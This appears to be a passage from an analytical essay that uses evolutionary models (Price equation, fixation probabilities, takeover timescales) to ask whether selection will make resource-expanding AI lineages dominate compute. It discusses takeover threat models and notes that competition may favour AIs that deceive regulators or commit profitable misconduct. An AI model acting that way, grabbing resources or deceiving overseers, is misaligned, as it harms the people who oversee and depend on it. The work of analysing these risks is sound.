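The Price and replicator equations hold in both cases. Hendrycks expects competition to push the world towards the first, while Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated when people breed it, as in the second. Control could also be divided. If a lineage's growth factor is a weighted average of the two rules, selection favours expansion once the weight on what lineages buy for themselves exceeds one third.

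## What must be assumed before selection predicts AI expansion?

Neither the Price equation nor the replicator equation can forecast AI expansion alone. With certain added premises, one can prove that the most expansionist lineage will take over. The proof is short, but several of the premises may well be false for AI.

### A conditional theorem

Suppose that:

1. A fixed list of lineages holds all the compute, and every lineage on the list has some at the start.
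2. Successors copy their predecessors' expansion trait perfectly, and no two lineages have the same amount of it.
3. Each lineage's growth factor is positive and depends only on the lineage and the current shares. A small change in the shares changes it only slightly.
4. In every possible mix, lineages with more of the trait grow faster.

Then the share of the most expansionist lineage tends to 100 per cent.

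To prove this, call the most expansionist lineage *k* and compare it with any rival *i*. A lineage's new share is its old share times *w*/*w̄*. In the ratio of two shares the average *w̄* cancels, which gives

*x*ᵢ′/*x*ₖ′ = (*x*ᵢ/*x*ₖ) × (*w*ᵢ/*w*ₖ)

The ratio *w*ᵢ/*w*ₖ is below 1 in every mix (premise 4) and varies smoothly over the possible mixes (premise 3), so it has a largest value, which is also below 1. If *ρ* is the largest such value among all the rivals, then after *t* periods each rival's compute relative to *k*'s is at most *ρ*^*t* times its starting value. This bound tends to zero as *t* grows, so *k* ends up with nearly all the compute.

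For the invented lineages A, B and C, with growth factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, *ρ* is 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. A and B together start with four times as much compute as C. After 35 periods they have at most 2.7 per cent as much, so C's share is at least 97 per cent. (It is in fact 99.)

The theorem is a discrete-time relative of the result that strictly dominated strategies die out. The winner is only the most expansionist lineage on the list, and it might not be very expansionist. The losers can also keep growing. Over those 35 periods, A's compute grows 28-fold while its share falls from a half to 0.005 per cent. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes being outcompeted in this sense from dying out. Bostrom thinks a vanishing share would still be a disaster if the winners used up resources that the losers would have put to better use, and he doubts that the losers could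 keep their property for long.

Some ways the theorem can fail are already familiar. Faulty copying can eliminate expansionists, frequency dependence can stop their spread partway, and people who control compute can reverse premise 4. Even the sign of the effect may depend on whether the lineages are models or companies.

Premise 3 rules out an important case, in which the advantage of expansion fades over time. Suppose an expansionist lineage starts with 20 per cent of all compute and grows faster than everything else by 25 per cent in the first period, 11 per cent in the second, 6.25 per cent in the third, and 1/(*n* + 1)² in period *n*. It always grows faster than its rivals, but the advantages multiplied together raise its compute relative to theirs by a factor of only 1.84, so its share never exceeds 32 per cent. With an advantage of 1/(*n* + 1), its share would approach 100 per cent,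 though it would need 790 periods to reach 99 per cent. Advantages might fade like this if expansion speeds a lineage's growth mainly while there are spare chips and building sites to buy.

### What a lineage wants and what it does

Selection acts on how a lineage uses its resources now. Its eventual goals for those resources are a separate trait and may not affect growth at all. Suppose that growth again equals one plus the fraction reinvested, and that three lineages differ as follows.

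| Lineage | What it wants in the end | Reinvests now | Starting share | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | Expansion for its own sake | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Patient builder | Hospitals, once it is rich | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| Impatient builder | Hospitals now | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Average reinvestment rises from 30 to 50 per cent, as a selection argument would predict. But the ratio of the patient builder's compute to the grower's stays at nine to one, because the two behave identically. The grower's share doubles only because the impatient builder disappears. The covariance of fitness and final values is zero between the two lineages that remain.

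This is the strategy-stealing assumption again, and it creates a tension between the two main arguments about power-seeking, instrumental convergence and selection. The stronger instrumental convergence is, the less a system's final values affect its growth, and the weaker the selection for expansionist values. The two arguments still support each other as predictions of behaviour. Systems that plan well will accumulate resources to serve their goals, and among systems that plan badly, those with a direct drive to accumulate will outgrow the rest.

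The economists' theorems also suggest that competition favours patient lineages, which save more, whatever their goals. That is only mildly reassuring, since those goals may be anything. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes an optimistic argument by Paul Christiano and expresses doubt that the future would go well even if those who share our values had a disproportionate influence on it.

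Patience also protects only values that can be acted on later. A lineage can postpone building hospitals until the competition is over, but one that refuses to deceive regulators has to refuse during the competition. Much of what people want from AI likewise can't be postponed. Selection may therefore strongly disfavor AIs that turn down profitable misconduct, while having little effect on AIs that hope to do good later.

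Bostrom's scenarios involve values that cannot be postponed until competition ends. In one, minds running as software outsource more and more of their abilities to specialised modules, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. In another, conscious workers survive but only work. He expects agents that maintain conscious life and leisure to lose ground to agents that maximise fitness, and suggests that some might survive only by permanently suppressing those inclinations. A lineage that gave up consciousness during the competition would have to be able to restore it afterwards and still want to.

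Even a value that can wait may slow a lineage's growth slightly, for example because checking that successors still hold it takes effort. If this lowers the growth rate by 0.001 per period, a rival without the value grows relative to the lineage by a factor of only 1.1 over 100 periods, but by about 150 over 5,000. How much selection acts on deferred values therefore depends on how long the competition lasts.

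Selection might last longest in space colonisation. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch seeds towards new ones. He assumes that colonists' values are diverse or can mutate, that colonies act on their values independently, that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, and that this process has run for long enough. Under these assumptions, colonists at the leading edge must travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

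Suppose each colony at the frontier typically had ten surviving daughter colonies. A colony that launched its seeds earlier, even if only two survived as a result, would still multiply, and its descendants would get ahead of the others. Colonies can keep trading survivors for speed until, on average, one seed from each colony survives. By this argument, selection at the frontier maximises speed, and the number of colonies there stops growing.

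Hanson's model has short hops and many generations. *Space races* contrasts it with long-range settlement, which has few generations and so gives selection fewer chances to act. The prediction also depends on what the winners want. Hanson expects colonists who fall behind to hurry to catch up, leaving few behind to exploit what remains. But a lineage that planned to settle down once it fell behind would behave like any other while it was in front. Selection at the frontier could favor lineages that hurry to catch up over those that settle down only if stragglers often regained the lead.

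### Ten firms and a run of luck

The theorem leaves out chance, which can decide the outcome when there are few competitors. Suppose ten firms each run one AI system. At every renewal, each firm copies one of the ten systems in use at random, but the single expansionist system is 5 per cent more likely to be chosen than any other. Eventually all ten firms will run descendants of the same system, which may not be the expansionist one.

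This is the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the standard formula for the chance that one new variant takes over, which Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura derived. In its simplest form it is

chance of takeover = (1 − *e*^(−2*s*)) / (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*))

where *s* is the variant's advantage and *N* the size of the population. For *s* = 0.05 and *N* = 10, the chance is 15 per cent. With no advantage it would be 10 per cent, so one of the nine less expansionist systems still wins 85 per cent of the time.

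The formula is an approximation that works best for large populations and small advantages. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, set it beside an exact formula for the Moran model, in which one firm at a time would switch systems:

chance of takeover = (1 − 1/(1 + *s*)) / (1 − 1/(1 + *s*)^*N*)

This gives 12.3 per cent. Chance matters more here because the number of copies each system leaves varies more. Even an expansionist with a 50 per cent advantage would take over only about a third of the time.

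Chance can still matter when an AI system runs as many thousands of copies, because its effect depends on how many copies succeed or fail independently. For a variant that starts with a share *p* of the population, the numerator of the first formula becomes 1 − *e*^(−2*Nsp*). The table keeps the advantage at 5 per cent and the starting share at a tenth.

| Independent units | Expansionist units at the start | Chance of takeover | Chance with no advantage |
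|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

If ten firms each replace all their copies at once, ten thousand copies spread over those firms belong nearer the first row than the last. Biologists handle such cases with an effective population size, which Joshi and colleagues say is almost always smaller than the actual one.

Having few competitors makes each outcome less certain, but it does not necessarily weaken selection on average. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* illustrates this with two individuals. The first leaves zero or one descendant with equal probability, and the second leaves one or two with equal probability. The second type's share starts at 1/2. In an infinite population with the same mix, it would rise to 3/4. With only two individuals, there are four equally likely results. The share rises to 1 in two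 of them, rises to 2/3 in another and stays at 1/2 in the last. The average gain is 7/24, compared with 6/24 in the infinite population. It is larger because chance sometimes makes total reproduction very low, and selection changes shares most in those cases.

Joshi and colleagues add a case that could favour expansion, in which a variant changes the size of the whole population, including its rivals. If the variant enlarges the population, it is less likely to disappear by chance while it is rare. For example, a variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent that starts as one of 100 individuals has a 1.1 per cent chance of taking over if the population stays the same size. The chance is more than 3 per cent if the population grows in proportion to the variant's share and would reach 10,000 once the variant had taken over. An AI lineage that built power stations for everyone's use might benefit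 in the same way.

### How long a takeover takes

When two types grow at fixed continuous rates, the ratio of their shares grows exponentially at the difference between the rates. Going from 1 to 99 per cent means going from a ratio of 1/99 to a ratio of 99, which is a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so

time from 1 to 99 per cent = 9.2 / difference in growth rates

With a difference of 0.05 per generation, this takes 184 generations. In the first 48, the faster type grows only from 1 to 10 per cent, so the change would be easy to miss.

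How long 184 generations take depends on the length of a generation. At Lo and Zhao's three months to a year per generation, the takeover would take 46 to 184 years. If AI systems could copy themselves and compete within a day, it would take about six months.

The advantage also has to persist while selection acts. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that technology has recently changed too fast for the practices best suited to one stage to spread everywhere before the next begins. Farming, by contrast, had thousands of years to spread. It spread because farmers could feed larger populations and so tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Assadi expects selection to have more time again if technological change ever slows. Weak selection among today's fast-changing institutions is therefore poor evidence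 about the distant future.

### Changes that are never reversed

The long-run growth rate accounts for a changing environment by averaging growth over all the conditions a lineage could meet, which assumes that conditions keep recurring. *Taming fitness* (Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, 2020) shows why this assumption matters with a game in which one coin nearly always lands heads and another nearly always lands tails. If players roll a die before every toss to choose the coin, someone who always bets on heads wins about half the time in the long run. If they roll it only once, at the start, the same person wins either nearly always or hardly ever, so the average of one half is wrong for every single game.

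AI law could change from period to period or be settled permanently. Suppose an expansionist lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 each period under permissive law and 0.9 under strict law, while its rival always grows by 1.2. If the law were equally likely to be permissive or strict in each period, the expansionist's long-run growth factor would be √(1.5 × 0.9), or about 1.16 per period, and it would lose to its rival. If legislators settled the law permanently, this average would not apply, and the expansionist would win easily under permissive law or lose badly under strict law.

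A forecaster could average over a period long enough for the law to change back and forth many times. Doulcier and colleagues reply that over such a long period a type's descendants will have mutated into other types, so the average no longer distinguishes the types' prospects. If retraining changed 5 per cent of a lineage's successors per generation, 36 per cent of its lines of descent would be unchanged after 20 generations, but only about one in 28,000 after 200.

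They conclude that no single fitness value can both explain and predict over the long run, and recommend methods such as adaptive dynamics, which tracks how a population and its environment change each other. The modeler checks whether a rare newcomer could spread under the conditions current residents create, then checks again once the residents have changed. For AI, this would mean forecasting one step at a time, a much more modest goal than predicting who eventually dominates.

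### Traits that travel together

Premise 4 concerns the growth of whole lineages, each of which has many traits. Expansion could raise growth and still become less common if the lineages that expand more also have other traits that lower growth. Suppose a lineage's growth is *w* = *z* + 2*u* − 0.5, where *z* is the fraction it reinvests and *u* is the fraction of its users who renew their contracts.

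| Lineage | Share | Reinvests | Users who renew | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 80% | 1.4 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

In this population, lineages that reinvest more keep fewer of their users. The covariance of fitness and reinvestment splits into a direct and an indirect part:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = 1 × Var(*z*) + 2 × Cov(*z*, *u*) = 0.0244 − 0.0348 = −0.0104

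Average reinvestment falls from 24 to 23.2 per cent in the first period, and C eventually loses out, even though reinvesting more would help any lineage that kept its users. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced this way of separating direct from indirect selection in 1983. The method works only if the analyst has measured all the traits that matter.

A tendency to expand could also spread without helping growth, if the most capable systems happened to have it. Developers could stop this by training capable systems without the tendency, but that may be difficult if capability and the tendency both depend on skill at long-range planning.

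### Who could end the competition?

The theorem's conclusion does not follow if someone gains enough control to change the growth rule or the list of lineages. Bostrom considers both possibilities, and thinks that preventing new fitness-maximisers from arising would not be enough, because some people already have such preferences. The theorem supports him, since a lineage needs only some compute at the start, however little. With a growth advantage of 0.05, starting from one part in a million instead of 1 per cent delays the takeover by about 184 generations.

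He therefore proposes changing what makes a lineage fit, for example with taxes and subsidies. Suppose that, in the original population of A, B and C, a government takes 45 per cent of the compute that lineages buy through reinvestment and gives it to A. In the first period, A and C then both grow by a factor of about 1.27, and B by 1.16. Total compute grows by 1.24, as it would without the tax. To keep A level with C as B's share shrinks, the government has to raise the tax towards 57 per cent, and total growth falls towards 1.21.

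In a neighbouring country with the same three lineages and no tax, total compute would also grow by 1.24 at first, but the rate would climb towards 1.5 as C took over. The taxing country's share of the world's compute would then tend to zero. Bostrom argues more generally that a local power that restrains competition at home exposes itself to selection at a higher level, so only a "singleton" could control evolution. He uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a dominant AI, or a stable alliance.

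Assadi allows for more possibilities. A world government or strong coordination between states might end competition, and a strong advantage for defenders might let communities ignore it. With that advantage, restrained communities would keep what they had while their share of the total fell. In Assadi's calculation, someone who gives each of these three conditions an even chance, assuming the ones before it have failed, should put the chance that none holds at 12.5 per cent. If competition is bound to decide the future whenever all three are absent, this is a lower bound on the probability that it will do so. That is a strong assumption, given how many other premises the selection argument needs.

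The timing of coordination also matters. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement made after expansionists have gained most of the compute will probably reflect what the expansionists want.

The remaining possibility is that AI fixes values in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Such lock-in ends the competition if one institution governs everyone. If several rivals each lock in different values, it sustains the competition, because perfect copying is one of the theorem's premises. Every lineage, including the most expansionist one, would then stay as expansionist as it already was.

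### Measuring the premises

A forecast of AI expansion needs evidence on each premise in the table except the one about final values. That premise matters only for predicting what AI systems will want, since their behaviour can become more expansionist even if it is false.

| Premise | What would measure it | Which way failure pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen lineages carry the trait | Whether models or companies keep it from one release to the next | Either way |
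| No newcomers | Compute held by models without predecessors, and how expansionist they are | Towards the newcomers' level of expansion |
| Faithful copying | The same behavioural tests on predecessors and successors | Usually against expansion, but towards it if retraining often creates expansionists |
| Expansion raises growth in every mix, by a margin that does not fade | Experiments that vary reinvestment, repeated as expansionists gain share | Against a takeover |
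| People do not reward restraint more than expansion pays | How operators and customers allot compute | Against expansion |
| Final values affect present behaviour | Whether systems with different goals act alike when resources are at stake | Towards no selection on final values |
| Many independent units | How often copies fail, or lose customers, together | Towards chance, which usually hurts a rare expansionist |
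| Enough time | The growth advantage multiplied by the generations it lasts | Towards the present mix |
| Conditions that stay the same or keep recurring | How often laws, prices and technology change, and whether they change back | Either way |
| Other traits do not cancel the advantage | Growth compared across many lineages, with several traits measured at once | Against expansion |
| Nobody ends the competition | The share of compute under one actor or an enforced agreement | Towards whatever those in control want |
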